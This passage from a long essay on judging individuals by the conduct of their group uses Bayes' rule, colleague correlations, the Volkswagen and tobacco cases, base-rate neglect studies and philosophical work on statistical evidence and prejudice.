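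| 0.5 | 55% | 78% | 96% |

This table illustrates Mill's puzzle, since one guilty member at r = 0.5 moves the estimate further than 20 guilty members out of 20 do at r = 0.01. In practice, anyone who examined 20 random members and found all of them guilty would conclude that r = 0.01 was the wrong starting value, because a group with a rate near 10% would almost never produce that result.

Suppose there are 1,000 professions, and on average 10% of a profession's members are guilty. If r is 0.01, nearly all of the professions have rates between about 4% and 16%, so a member's guilt is weak evidence of which profession they belong to. If r is 0.5, fewer than one member in a hundred is guilty in about 620 of the professions, and more than half are guilty in about 80. A guilty member picked at random from all the professions then probably comes from one of the bad ones, so their colleagues are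 more likely to be guilty too.

The formula assumes that the first member was picked without regard to guilt, so a case that came to notice because of the guilt is weaker evidence, for the reasons that applied to the list of cardiologists. Also, r reflects uncertainty about the group's rate of guilt as much as any connection between the members, so it shrinks as the rate becomes better known. Once the regulator has audited 100 randomly chosen brokers and found 30 guilty, one more guilty broker raises the estimate for the next by less than a percentage point.

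### How alike are colleagues?

Measuring r directly would take audits of several members in each of many groups, which hardly anybody has. Research on why people misbehave at work gives a rough idea of its size. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research for the CIPD, a British professional body for personnel managers. Much of what it says about how much persons and organisations each matter comes from a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño. The meta-analysis covers 136 samples with 43,914 people and sorts the causes of unethical choices into "bad apples" (the person), "bad cases" (the issue at hand) and "bad barrels" (the organisation).

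All of these mattered and none dominated. A Machiavellian personality, meaning a cynical and manipulative one, had a correlation of 0.27 with unethical choices. A less developed sense of moral principle and a habit of blaming outside forces had weaker links, and age and sex hardly mattered once other factors were taken into account. In organisations, a climate of self-interest went with more unethical choices, and climates of concern for others or respect for rules went with fewer, with correlations of about 0.14 to 0.31 in size. Having a written code of ethics made very little difference, but enforcing it made more.

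These are correlations between a person's choices and something about the person or the workplace, whereas r is a correlation between two people, but r can be calculated from them. Suppose that the climate two colleagues share has a correlation of 0.3 with each one's conduct, and that nothing else connects them. The two correlations then multiply, so r is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the middle row of the table above. Discovering that one executive is guilty would then raise the estimate for another in the same firm from 10% to 18%.

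If the three kinds of climate were unrelated, their contributions would add up to an r of about 0.2, and the estimate would rise to 28%. They surely overlap, so their true combined contribution is smaller. It is probably smaller still because the studies measured climate as employees perceived it, and two people in the same office may perceive it differently. Coordination, which these studies didn't cover, could make r much larger.

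Personal characteristics make colleagues alike only if the firm or profession selects for them. Even if all members of a group were equally Machiavellian, this trait alone would give an r of only 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07.

So the research supports looking harder at the rest of a firm when one executive is guilty, but it gives little reason to assume that the others are guilty too. The value of r should be lower still for two people in different firms, who don't share a climate, unless something else connects them.

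### What makes members alike, and how to tell

*Selection into the role* could connect people in different firms, because a profession may attract or promote a certain kind of person. Barends and colleagues report another meta-analysis, of 245 samples, in which narcissism correlated at 0.43 with misbehaviour at work, although they rate its evidence as limited. If a profession promotes people who are good at advertising themselves, it may unintentionally fill its top posts with narcissists. To show that selection is the cause, a researcher would have to find that people differed before they took up the role, for example by comparing the candidates who got the job with those who didn't. It would also help to know whether people who misbehaved in one firm keep doing so after they move to another. If selection is the cause, suspicion should extend to everybody who was selected in the same way,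 but not to members who got in some other way.

*Shared incentives* can make strangers behave alike. Barends and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people to reach very difficult goals led to more cheating, especially by those who had just fallen short. They rate that effect as small. In another controlled study, people were readier to misbehave on their organisation's behalf when it was competing with others. Monitoring had the largest effect in this area. Across 19 experiments with 2,575 participants, it reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Members of a profession that nobody inspects therefore share a cause of misconduct, whatever they are like as individuals. If an incentive is causing misconduct, the misconduct should rise and fall with it. For example, if brokers earn a bonus for 50 sales and far more of them report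 50 or 51 than 48 or 49, the bonus is probably influencing their reports. The evidence is stronger if that gap disappears when the firm abolishes the bonus.

*Shared culture* is narrower, since people pick it up from those around them. Across 33 experiments with 3,681 participants, social influences such as seeing other people cheat raised unethical behaviour by 0.48 standard deviations. This means the average person under such influence behaved less ethically than roughly 68% of the people who were not. Many of these experiments used students in laboratories who had known one another for an hour at most, so the effect could be larger or smaller among people who have worked together for years. Signs of shared culture would include newcomers who arrive honest and grow more like their colleagues, and offices of the same firm that behave differently despite having the same pay scheme.

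In the 2010 meta-analysis, people were less likely to make an unethical choice when their peers agreed that it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.34. So r probably depends on the offence. If brokers regard exaggerating a policy's benefits as normal salesmanship but stealing a client's premium as disgraceful, one broker who exaggerates is a fair sign that others do, while one who steals is much weaker evidence about the rest.

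*Direct coordination* is the strongest link between members' conduct. Nobody can fix prices alone, so if Sotheby's had a price-fixing arrangement with Christie's, then Christie's had one with Sotheby's, and r between the parties is 1. Proof consists of records of meetings, messages or payments, or testimony from someone who took part. Similar behaviour is not enough, because competitors who face the same costs often do the same thing at the same time, as petrol stations do when they all raise prices after crude oil gets dearer. Proof of coordination is evidence against everyone in the arrangement, but we can infer little from it about anybody outside.

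A plausible link between the conduct of a group's members may not exist. Arthur Andersen's other clients shared an auditor with Enron, but Dyck and colleagues found that they were not significantly worse than other companies. Investors who sold shares in those clients because of Enron's misconduct were relying on a correlation that nobody had checked.

### Volkswagen and the other carmakers

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles to make them look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. American buyers then turned against other German makers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which had made no such admission. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the amount buyers were willing to pay for one of these makers' vehicles fell by an average of $2,057, and that the makers' annual sales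 fell by 34.6%.

Bachmann and colleagues got these figures in part by comparing how the German makers' sales changed after the scandal with how sales changed for makers from other countries over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all carmakers alike, such as fuel prices. The comparison would exaggerate the loss if buyers who gave up on German cars switched to the other makers, because those makers' sales would rise as the German makers' sales fell. Bachmann and colleagues also estimated a model of demand, which can allow for buyers switching between brands.

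If suspicion was the only reason for the lower price, the formula shows roughly what buyers believed. Suppose a buyer would pay $10,000 less for a car if they were certain its maker had cheated. A fall of $2,057 then implies a rise of about 21 percentage points in the chance that BMW or Mercedes-Benz had done the same. With a base rate of 10%, r was about 0.23. The $10,000 is a guess, and some buyers probably suspected no one and just expected German cars to lose resale value. Still, a correlation of 0.23 between two competing companies is more than climate alone would be likely to produce between two executives of the same company. Did buyers have a reason to assume such a strong correlation?

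There was some reason to expect other carmakers to behave like Volkswagen, though it had little to do with nationality. European regulators tested diesel cars with a fixed laboratory routine, so a maker could save money by building cars that were clean in the test and dirty elsewhere. Every company that sold diesel cars in Europe had this incentive, including French, American and Japanese ones. In 2016 the UK Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel models. It found no maker outside the Volkswagen group using software like Volkswagen's, but on the road the newest models emitted on average about six times as much nitrogen oxide as the laboratory limit allowed.

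Volkswagen's conduct was therefore good evidence of how dirty other makers' diesels were, but not of whether those makers had cheated in the same way. A buyer who wanted a clean car had reason to avoid diesels from nearly any maker, but not to prefer a French diesel to a German one. The other German makers lost sales because buyers generalized from Volkswagen to German carmakers, when the shared incentive was a reason to generalize to makers of diesel cars.

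Investigations of the two German makers ended differently. Munich prosecutors closed an inquiry into BMW in 2019 with a fine of €8.5 million for poor quality control, having found no evidence that it had fitted cheating software on purpose. Daimler, which then made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion, without admitting liability, to settle claims by the US authorities that about 250,000 of its diesel vehicles contained undisclosed devices that weakened their emissions controls. Buyers who suspected both companies were probably closer to the truth about Daimler than about BMW, but they could not have distinguished between the two on the basis of Volkswagen's conduct.

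The German makers did coordinate on another matter. In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Volkswagen and BMW had to pay €875 million between them, and Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement. This is good evidence that all three put profit before clean air. It isn't evidence that they had all rigged their tests, which each could have done alone.

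The largest examination of other makers so far, a case against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, reached the first stage of judgement in London on 10 July 2026. The carmakers largely won, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, explains that the trial dealt with a selection of 20 of their cars, and that about 1.6 million people are suing carmakers in 13 group actions. The judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the main allegations but found some faults. Her ruling also binds about 800,000 similar claims against other makers.

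The limited breaches may still lead to compensation, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, and lawyers for the vehicle owners said in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would seek permission to appeal. The judge was also ruling on whether the systems in these cars were prohibited "defeat devices", and a car can pass that legal test and still pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory. But many people took Volkswagen's guilt to mean that the whole industry had cheated in the same way, and five makers have now mostly won a long trial on that question. Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, most of it in the United States.

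### The tobacco companies

The case against a whole industry was stronger in *United States v. Philip Morris*. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US federal court in Washington ruled that the leading American cigarette companies had broken federal racketeering law by conspiring for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Her judgment runs to more than 1,600 pages, mostly findings drawn from the companies' own documents and from testimony.

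The documents made it unnecessary to guess at r. In December 1953 the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking to cancer. Together they hired a public relations firm, and a few weeks later they published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to cooperate with those responsible for public health. They also set up a common research body, and the judge found that it had served to prolong doubt. A critic in 1954 who knew only that one company had misled its customers would have had to guess about the others, but by 2006 there was a record of what the companies had agreed to do and what each had done to carry it out.

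This also made it possible to leave out Liggett, a smaller cigarette maker that had broken with the others in the 1990s, when it acknowledged that smoking causes disease and is addictive, and handed over internal documents. Judge Kessler decided that Liggett was not likely to break the law again, so her orders against the other companies did not apply to it.

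## Judge one person from the base rate and the evidence about that person

Judge Kessler could leave Liggett out of her orders because she had evidence about Liggett as well as about the cigarette industry. Anyone who judges one member of a group needs both kinds of information. Some people hear a vivid story about a person and forget how rare the misconduct is, while others know how common it is in the group and overlook the evidence about that person.

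### Ignoring the base rate

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a hit-and-run accident involving a cab at night, in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. When the court tests her in similar conditions, she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

Most people answer 80%, but the right answer is 41%. If the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs, she would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but she would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs she called blue would be blue. In odds, 15 to 85 multiplied by 80 to 20 gives 12 to 17. The cab was probably green, because there are many more green cabs for her to mistake for blue ones.

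The people who answer 80% understand the 15% figure well enough. When the experimenters left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%, but people stopped using that figure once they had a witness.

Doctors make the same mistake. In 1978 researchers told 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and that a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, almost half said 95%. The chance is about 2%, because for every ill person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too.

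In earlier experiments, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) gave 171 people short descriptions of men supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. One was Jack, a conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Half of the people believed that the group had 30 engineers, and the other half believed that it had 70. On average, the first half put the chance that a man was an engineer at 50% and the second half at 55%. The answers should have been much further apart, because a description that justifies 50% when there are 30 engineers justifies 84% when there are 70.

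The experimenters wrote one description, of a man called Dick, to give no clue to his profession. He was 30, married, able, and popular with his colleagues. Both halves of the participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, each half correctly gave its base rate, 30% or 70%. So an uninformative description was enough to make people ignore the base rate.

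Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, found something similar with Democrats and Republicans who read about a political candidate. Participants relied less on their opinion of the candidate's party when they had read personal details that had no bearing on how to vote. Details that people often use to judge character had more of this effect than plainly trivial ones. A magazine profile that dwells on an executive's childhood may similarly lead readers to give less weight to what they know about executives in general.

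People do use a base rate when it seems to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman changed the taxi problem so that the two companies were the same size but green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical answer fell from 80% to 60%, presumably because people inferred that green cab drivers were reckless.

Koehler (1996) reviewed the research in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists have overstated these findings, because people almost always use base rates to some degree. People use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think in frequencies such as "12 of 29 cabs", and when the rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual. Even in the experiment with the engineers, the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. In *A farewell to normative null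 hypothesis testing in base rate research*, Koehler (1997) agreed with a critic that how the findings look depends on what they are compared with. The difference in the engineer experiment was larger than it would be if people ignored base rates, but much smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

Koehler's conditions suggest that people may well neglect the base rate when they judge executives. Hardly anyone learns from experience how often chief executives mislead their boards, and news reports about one of them seldom give the rate.

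### Ignoring the person

In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that the woman had not neglected the base rate, since a black man in the lobby was very probably an attendant.

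But she had neglected the evidence about Franklin. He told her that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was wearing a suit. Suppose that attendants outnumbered members by 50 to 1 among the black men in the club, and that one attendant in 1,000 was out of uniform. A member was then 1,000 times as likely as an attendant to be wearing a suit, so the suit changes the odds from 50 to 1 that Franklin was an attendant to 20 to 1 that he was not. On numbers like these the woman's guess was not rational, though Gendler allows that it perhaps was, despite the suit.

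A reader who has decided that executives lie makes the same mistake if they ignore the record of an executive who reported her own company's errors to the regulator.

### One executive, worked through

A former finance director says that Dr Hale, a company's chief executive, misled the board about how soon the company would run out of money. Suppose that 10% of chief executives have misled their boards about something important. This is an assumption, because Dyck and colleagues' 10% estimate was for the share of firms that commit securities fraud, which is a different offence. Suppose also that 60% of the guilty and 10% of the others face an accusation like this one, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

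1 to 9 × 6 = 6 to 9, or a 40% chance that Dr Hale misled the board

If the base rate were 30%, the same testimony would give a different result:

3 to 7 × 6 = 18 to 7, or a 72% chance

Two people can therefore agree about the witness and still disagree about whether Dr Hale probably did it. To get past 50%, someone who starts from 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9, while someone who starts from 30% needs a ratio above about 2.3.

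The likelihood ratio of 6 is also open to dispute. If finance directors fall out with their chief executives so often that 20% of honest chief executives face such accusations, the ratio is 3 and the probability falls from 40% to 25%.

Suppose the company's lawyer also says that Dr Hale misled the board. If the lawyer saw it himself, and his accusation also has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds rise from 6:9 to 36:9, a chance of 80%. If he is only repeating what the finance director told him, he would say it whether or not it was true, so his accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 40%.

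Real witnesses often fall between these two cases. Suppose there is an even chance that the lawyer is only repeating the story and an even chance that he formed his own view. If Dr Hale misled the board, the chance that he accuses her is 50% plus half of 60%, or 80%. If she didn't, it is 50% plus half of 10%, or 55%. The ratio is about 1.5, which raises the chance that she misled the board from 40% to 49%. How much a second witness adds therefore depends on where he got his information, and ten newspapers that all quote the finance director provide no more evidence than one.

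Finally, suppose that the minutes of a board meeting record Dr Hale explaining exactly what the witnesses say she hid. Perhaps half of honest chief executives in her position could produce minutes like these, and 5% of dishonest ones could, because someone had edited the record. The likelihood ratio is then one-tenth, and multiplying by it lowers the odds that she is dishonest, just as multiplying by the ratio for an accusation raises them.

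| Evidence about Dr Hale | Chance if the base rate is 10% | Chance if the base rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| One witness | 40% | 72% |
| A second witness who only repeats the first | 40% | 72% |
| A second witness who may be repeating the first | 49% | 79% |
| A second, independent witness | 80% | 94% |
| Two independent witnesses, and the minutes | 29% | 61% |
| One witness, and the minutes | 6% | 20% |

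Other people's misconduct affects this calculation only through the base rate. If another executive at Dr Hale's company had misled the board, and the correlation between colleagues were 0.09, the chance that Dr Hale had done the same would be 18% before any testimony, instead of 10%. The finance director's accusation would then raise it to 57%.

### Which group should the base rate come from?

Dr Hale is a chief executive who founded her company and trained as a scientist. Suppose that 10% of all chief executives have misled their boards, but 30% of those who founded their companies and 5% of those who trained as scientists. After the finance director's testimony, the chance that Dr Hale misled her board is 40% if we start from the rate for all chief executives, 72% if we start from the rate for founders, and 24% if we start from the rate for scientists, so we have to decide which rate to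 use.

People who are in all three classes could have a different rate from any one class. Suppose there are 1,000 chief executives. Of these, 100 are founders, 30 of whom are guilty, and 100 are scientists, five of whom are guilty. If ten people are both founders and scientists, anywhere from zero to five of them could be guilty. The rate for people like Dr Hale could therefore be between 0% and 50%, and we can't find it by averaging the rates for the three classes.

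A good reference class is defined by a feature that plausibly affects the conduct. Founders often control enough votes that their boards can't dismiss them, which could make them readier to mislead a board. A chemistry degree is less obviously relevant, although a scientist's training might include strict habits of reporting. The class also has to contain enough cases. If there were only 12 people like Dr Hale and one of them had misled a board, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from less than 1% to 38%. A wider class with a better-known rate is then often the safer choice, with the narrow one as a check. People should choose the class before working out the answer, because otherwise a critic will choose founders and a defender will choose scientists.

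Even the taxi problem contains a choice of this kind. The answer of 41% assumes that each company's share of the cabs is also its share of hit-and-run accidents. If the two companies had equal numbers of these accidents despite their different sizes, the prior chance that the cab was blue would be 50%, and the witness's report would raise it to 80%, so the popular answer would be right. Koehler complains that experimenters simply supply a base rate, when real-world base rates are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable.

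The same fact about a person can be used as a base rate or as individual evidence. *Are base rates a natural category of information* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's review, questions whether this division fits decisions outside the laboratory. For example, we could start from the rate of guilt among founders, which gives Dr Hale a prior of 30%. Or we could start from the 10% rate among all chief executives, which is odds of 1 to 9, and treat her being a founder as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 3.9, because 30% of the guilty chief executives are founders and only 7.8% of the innocent ones are. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 also gives 30%. But someone who started from the rate for founders and then applied the likelihood ratio would count the same fact twice and arrive at 62% before hearing from any witness.

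When several classes are defensible, it is more honest to report a range and say where it comes from, such as "24% if she is like other scientists who run companies, 72% if she is like other founders". Further evidence about the person narrows the range, to 65–94% with a second independent witness and 92–99% with a third. There is no need to settle on a class if the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. Otherwise, looking for another witness is usually more useful than arguing about the class.

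### Statistics in court

Even with a suitable reference class, the evidence that a person is probably guilty may come mainly from the group. Courts and philosophers have doubted whether this is enough to hold the person liable.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can show whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case, a claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more probable than not, and the chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. By that standard the organisers would seem to win, but they would then also win against each of the other 999 and collect a second payment from the 499 who had paid.

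In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) discusses a similar case. Mrs Smith breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a cab weaving across the road. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night, so there is a 60% chance that the cab was theirs. Most people would be uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay. In Thomson's criminal example, two men who both hate a third shoot at him independently, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills him. There is a 95% chance that it came from the first man's gun, but convicting him of murder rather than attempted murder seems wrong.

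Thomson suspects people feel that these cases lack evidence with a suitable causal connection to the defendant's having done the harm. She thinks lawyers mean this kind of evidence when they speak of *individualised evidence*. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it did. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why a red cab was weaving across the road. But Red Cab's share of the town's cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it.

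Statistics can count as individualised evidence on this definition. In Thomson's example, a rejected job applicant alleges racial discrimination and shows that the racial make-up of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. The employer's intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection. Similarly, a high rate of misconduct among founders is weak evidence about Dr Hale by itself. It comes closer to individualised evidence if founders commit misconduct because their boards can't dismiss them, and her board can't dismiss her either.

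Thomson rejects the explanation that courts prefer individualised evidence because it makes guilt more probable. Her own explanation begins with a lottery. Alfred knows that Bert has bought five of the 100 tickets, so he can be 95% confident that Bert will lose. But he doesn't *know* this, and if Bert does lose, Alfred's belief will have been right by luck. Alfred would do wrong to tell Bert "I know you are going to lose" if Bert might then throw his tickets away. A jury that returns a verdict also invites others to rely on its word, with serious consequences for the defendant. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Thomson, a correct verdict should not be correct just by luck.

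The strongest reply is that witnesses can be worse evidence than statistics. In the taxi problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was blue, but the chance that it was blue is only 41%. That is less than the 60% chance that Red Cab caused Mrs Smith's accident. Courts that accept such witnesses and refuse statistics will sometimes rule against the less likely culprit. Thomson accepts that individualised evidence can be weaker in this sense, but says people value it for something other than probability.

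A practical argument also supports Thomson's view. If 60% were enough, Red Cab would pay for every accident in which nobody saw the cab's colour, and Green Cab would pay for none. Green Cab's drivers would then have less reason to be careful.

The finance director's testimony is individualised evidence against Dr Hale, but how strongly the jury should believe it still depends on whether the base rate is 10% or 30%. Thomson's argument does not show that a jury should ignore the base rate once it has a witness.

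### Can a belief wrong someone?

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, the philosopher Rima Basu argues that people can wrong others by what they believe, even if the belief is true and they never reveal it. She describes a dinner after a philosophy conference. A guest with darker skin than most philosophers gets up from the table, and on the guest's way back another diner, Jim, asks why his water has not come. Most of the waiters have darker skin, so Jim's belief that the guest is a waiter fits his evidence. Basu thinks the guest has reason to resent the belief as well as the remark, because Jim looks at the guest as a scientist looks at a planet, as something whose behaviour he can predict.

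Her critics doubt that a belief can wrong someone. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* points out that someone who reasons fallaciously typically wrongs nobody and owes no apology. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) describes two linked problems. A moral duty to hold a belief seems to have nothing to do with whether the belief is true, so it looks like the wrong kind of reason for believing it. But if morality requires only the beliefs that the evidence already supports, the moral duty adds nothing to the evidence.

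A weaker view, which philosophers call *moral encroachment*, avoids much of this difficulty. It holds that the moral stakes can affect how much evidence someone needs before believing something outright. Basu observes that people demand more evidence in a criminal case than in a playground dispute. On this view, the probability that Dr Hale misled the board stays at 72%, and the moral stakes affect only whether that is enough to conclude that she did, rather than that she probably did.

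But the probabilities themselves can be unfair. If two people face the same accusation from equally good witnesses, Bayes' rule gives one of them a 40% chance of guilt and the other 72%, only because they belong to groups with different base rates. When the groups are races, and the rates differ because of past injustice, innocent members of the race with the higher rate face more suspicion than innocent members of the other.

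Gendler presents this as a dilemma for people who live in a society with racial inequality. They can avoid learning about such differences, or ignore them, which is irrational. Or they can learn about them, and the associations will come to mind when they meet individuals, even if they reject what the associations imply. Suppressing these associations takes effort. In experiments that Gendler cites, white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a black experimenter than to a white one, especially if they readily associated black faces with negative words. She also cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people accepted insurance prices based on the risks of a neighbourhood until they learned that those risks were correlated with race. She concludes that such a society appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

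*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* disputes that the drawbacks are unavoidable. It argues that people don't activate every association they have learned, and that they can arrange their surroundings so that the harmful ones don't come to mind. This may reduce the effort Gendler describes, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide openly whether to use a base rate, as an insurer does.

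In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, the philosopher Endre Begby argues that even a false and prejudiced belief about a group can be justified. He takes up an example from other philosophers about Solomon, a boy in an isolated farming village. Everyone has told Solomon that women are worse than men at abstract thinking, and no woman in the village has shown any aptitude for it. Solomon then goes to university and meets women who are very good at it. Begby argues that this gives him little reason to give up his belief, although the usual view is that keeping it would make him guilty of prejudice. Solomon believes only that women are *typically* worse, and a university selects its students for intelligence, so he would expect to meet clever women there even if his belief were true.

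A reader who believes that executives are typically dishonest can apply the selection effect in reverse and dismiss the honest ones she hears about as unrepresentative, for example because they were speaking at a conference on business ethics. Begby explains how someone can do this without any obvious mistake in reasoning. But his argument doesn't excuse Solomon for treating a particular woman as unintelligent. Begby says that Solomon has to recognise the abilities of the women he meets, whatever he believes about women in general.

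A justified belief can still harm the person it is about. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), Begby separates blame from the duty to put things right. A manager who rejected a good candidate because of a false belief that everyone around him shared may not deserve blame, but the candidate can still be entitled to compensation.

### Groups that people choose to join

Most of these moral objections concern race and sex, which nobody chooses. Some of the objections are weaker for chief executives, who chose a position that gives them power over other people.

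Basu holds that people owe more care to members of marginalised groups, because those members' self-respect depends more on others. She thinks that mistaking a white man at a Beyoncé concert for a member of staff wrongs him, but much less than the same mistake wrongs a guest like the one at the conference dinner. An executive with money, a public platform and a staff is seldom vulnerable in this way. Basu also raises a harder case, in which a black child in Chicago sees a white police officer and concludes that he has probably brutalised people. In fact he never has, and he wishes that others would stop assuming the worst. The officer may well be hurt, but if people owe more care to those who are more vulnerable, the child owes the officer less care than the officer owes the child.

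Power also affects how much harm a mistake does. Thomson suggests comparing what someone loses by relying on a false claim with what they lose by failing to rely on a true one. An investor who wrongly suspects an honest chief executive may ask some unnecessary questions or miss a good investment, but she may lose her savings if she trusts a dishonest one. The executive is also usually better able to correct a mistaken suspicion, by publishing minutes or inviting an auditor, whereas a man whom a shop assistant takes for a thief because of his race may have no way to prove that he isn't one.

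A person's choice of role can also matter to the evidence, because selection and shared incentives make it more likely that whatever causes the role's base rate applies to each person in it.

Thomson's objection, however, doesn't depend on vulnerability or birth. Red Cab is a business that chose to run cabs, and the man who fired 95 pellets had tried to kill someone, but she thinks statistics alone are not enough to hold either liable for the particular harm. Nor does a person's choice of occupation make the base rate more accurate. In an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, a customer distrusts an honest used-car salesman because such salesmen are generally dishonest. Fricker thinks the customer has just been unlucky, but Begby replies that most people believe the stereotype because of anecdotes they have never checked. People who feel free to think badly of a profession have less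 reason to find out whether they are right.

Roles also vary in how much choice and power they involve. A trainee broker may have taken the only job on offer and have no authority over anyone. Suspicion that seems to be about a role may also be about something else. If people trust a foreign chief executive less than a local one with the same record, they are using nationality as the reference class, and the objections apply in full.

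A journalist can fairly ask Dr Hale to publish the minutes because she is a chief executive, and any chief executive might have to do so. But to write that she misled her board, the journalist needs evidence about Dr Hale herself.

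## Check for the errors that people make in experiments

A journalist who can do all the arithmetic about Dr Hale may still judge her by the last scandal he read about. Psychologists have studied how people reason from one member to a group and from a group to one member, and some of the mistakes they found are common enough that anyone making such a judgement should check for them.

### A case that people knew was untypical

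In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people an unflattering account of one welfare recipient. They told half the readers that she had been on welfare for about the usual length of time, and the other half that she had been on it for much longer than most recipients. The second group had reason to give her case less weight, but this information made almost no difference. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, the story made attitudes to welfare less favourable whether or not people believed she was typical.

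In the other experiment, people watched an interview with a man they believed was a prison guard. Some saw a humane guard and others a brutal one. Those who saw the humane guard had a better opinion of prison guards in general, and again it hardly mattered whether the experimenters had called him typical or untypical.

The readers were partly justified, because someone can be untypical in how long she has been on welfare but typical in other ways. Her story was still some evidence, but the figures should have made some difference. If these results hold for news stories, adding "most executives are not like this" to a story about a crooked executive will do little to protect the others.

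### Mistaking circumstances for character

People also misjudge why someone behaved badly, which affects what they expect of others in the same position. Nisbett and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people heard about an earlier study, whose participants had listened to someone in a nearby room who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. Some people learned that most participants had never helped or had helped only after a long delay, which should have suggested that something about the situation discouraged helping. But they were as likely to blame one unhelpful man's personality as were people who assumed that most of the others had rushed to help.

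A reader who learns that an executive exaggerated to investors may similarly blame his character, even if nearly everyone raising money in that industry exaggerates. The reader would then expect him to be dishonest at home and in his next job, though the cause may be how companies in his industry raise money.

In 1985, the psychologists Scott Allison and David Messick found a related mistake that people make about groups. They told participants about policy decisions made by a leader without a vote, by a popular vote with about half of the population taking part, or by one with more than 90% taking part. Participants inferred in all three cases that the members agreed with the decision, although a leader's own decision is no evidence of what the members think. Later experiments found that this error is stronger when people see a group as unlike their own, uniform, or hostile. It tends to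 disappear when they judge their own group, whose decisions they more readily explain by its voting rules. An outsider may therefore assume that a company's staff approve of a decision that many of them opposed.

### Reminding people of a scandal

The share of Americans who trusted their government to do the right thing fell sharply between 1972 and 1974. The Watergate scandal is the obvious explanation, but other events in those years may also have contributed. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Bless and Schwarz (1991) tested the effect of a scandal in an experiment with 32 students at the University of Mannheim. They used the Barschel affair, a recent West German scandal that resembled Watergate. Because the culprits were all Christian Democrats and the victims were Social Democrats, the experimenters chose students who had no party preference.

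Half of the students first wrote down the names of politicians who had taken part in the affair, and the others did this only at the end. All of them rated, from 1 to 11, the trustworthiness of West German politicians in general and of three named politicians who had not taken part in the affair. Some gave the general rating first, and others rated the named politicians first.

| What the students rated | Average without a reminder of the scandal | Average after a reminder |
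|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three named politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Three named politicians, rated after politicians in general | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Politicians in general, rated after the three named politicians | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The reminder lowered the students' trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in the three politicians they rated. Every student could name at least two of the culprits, so the reminder gave them no new information and no good reason to change either rating.

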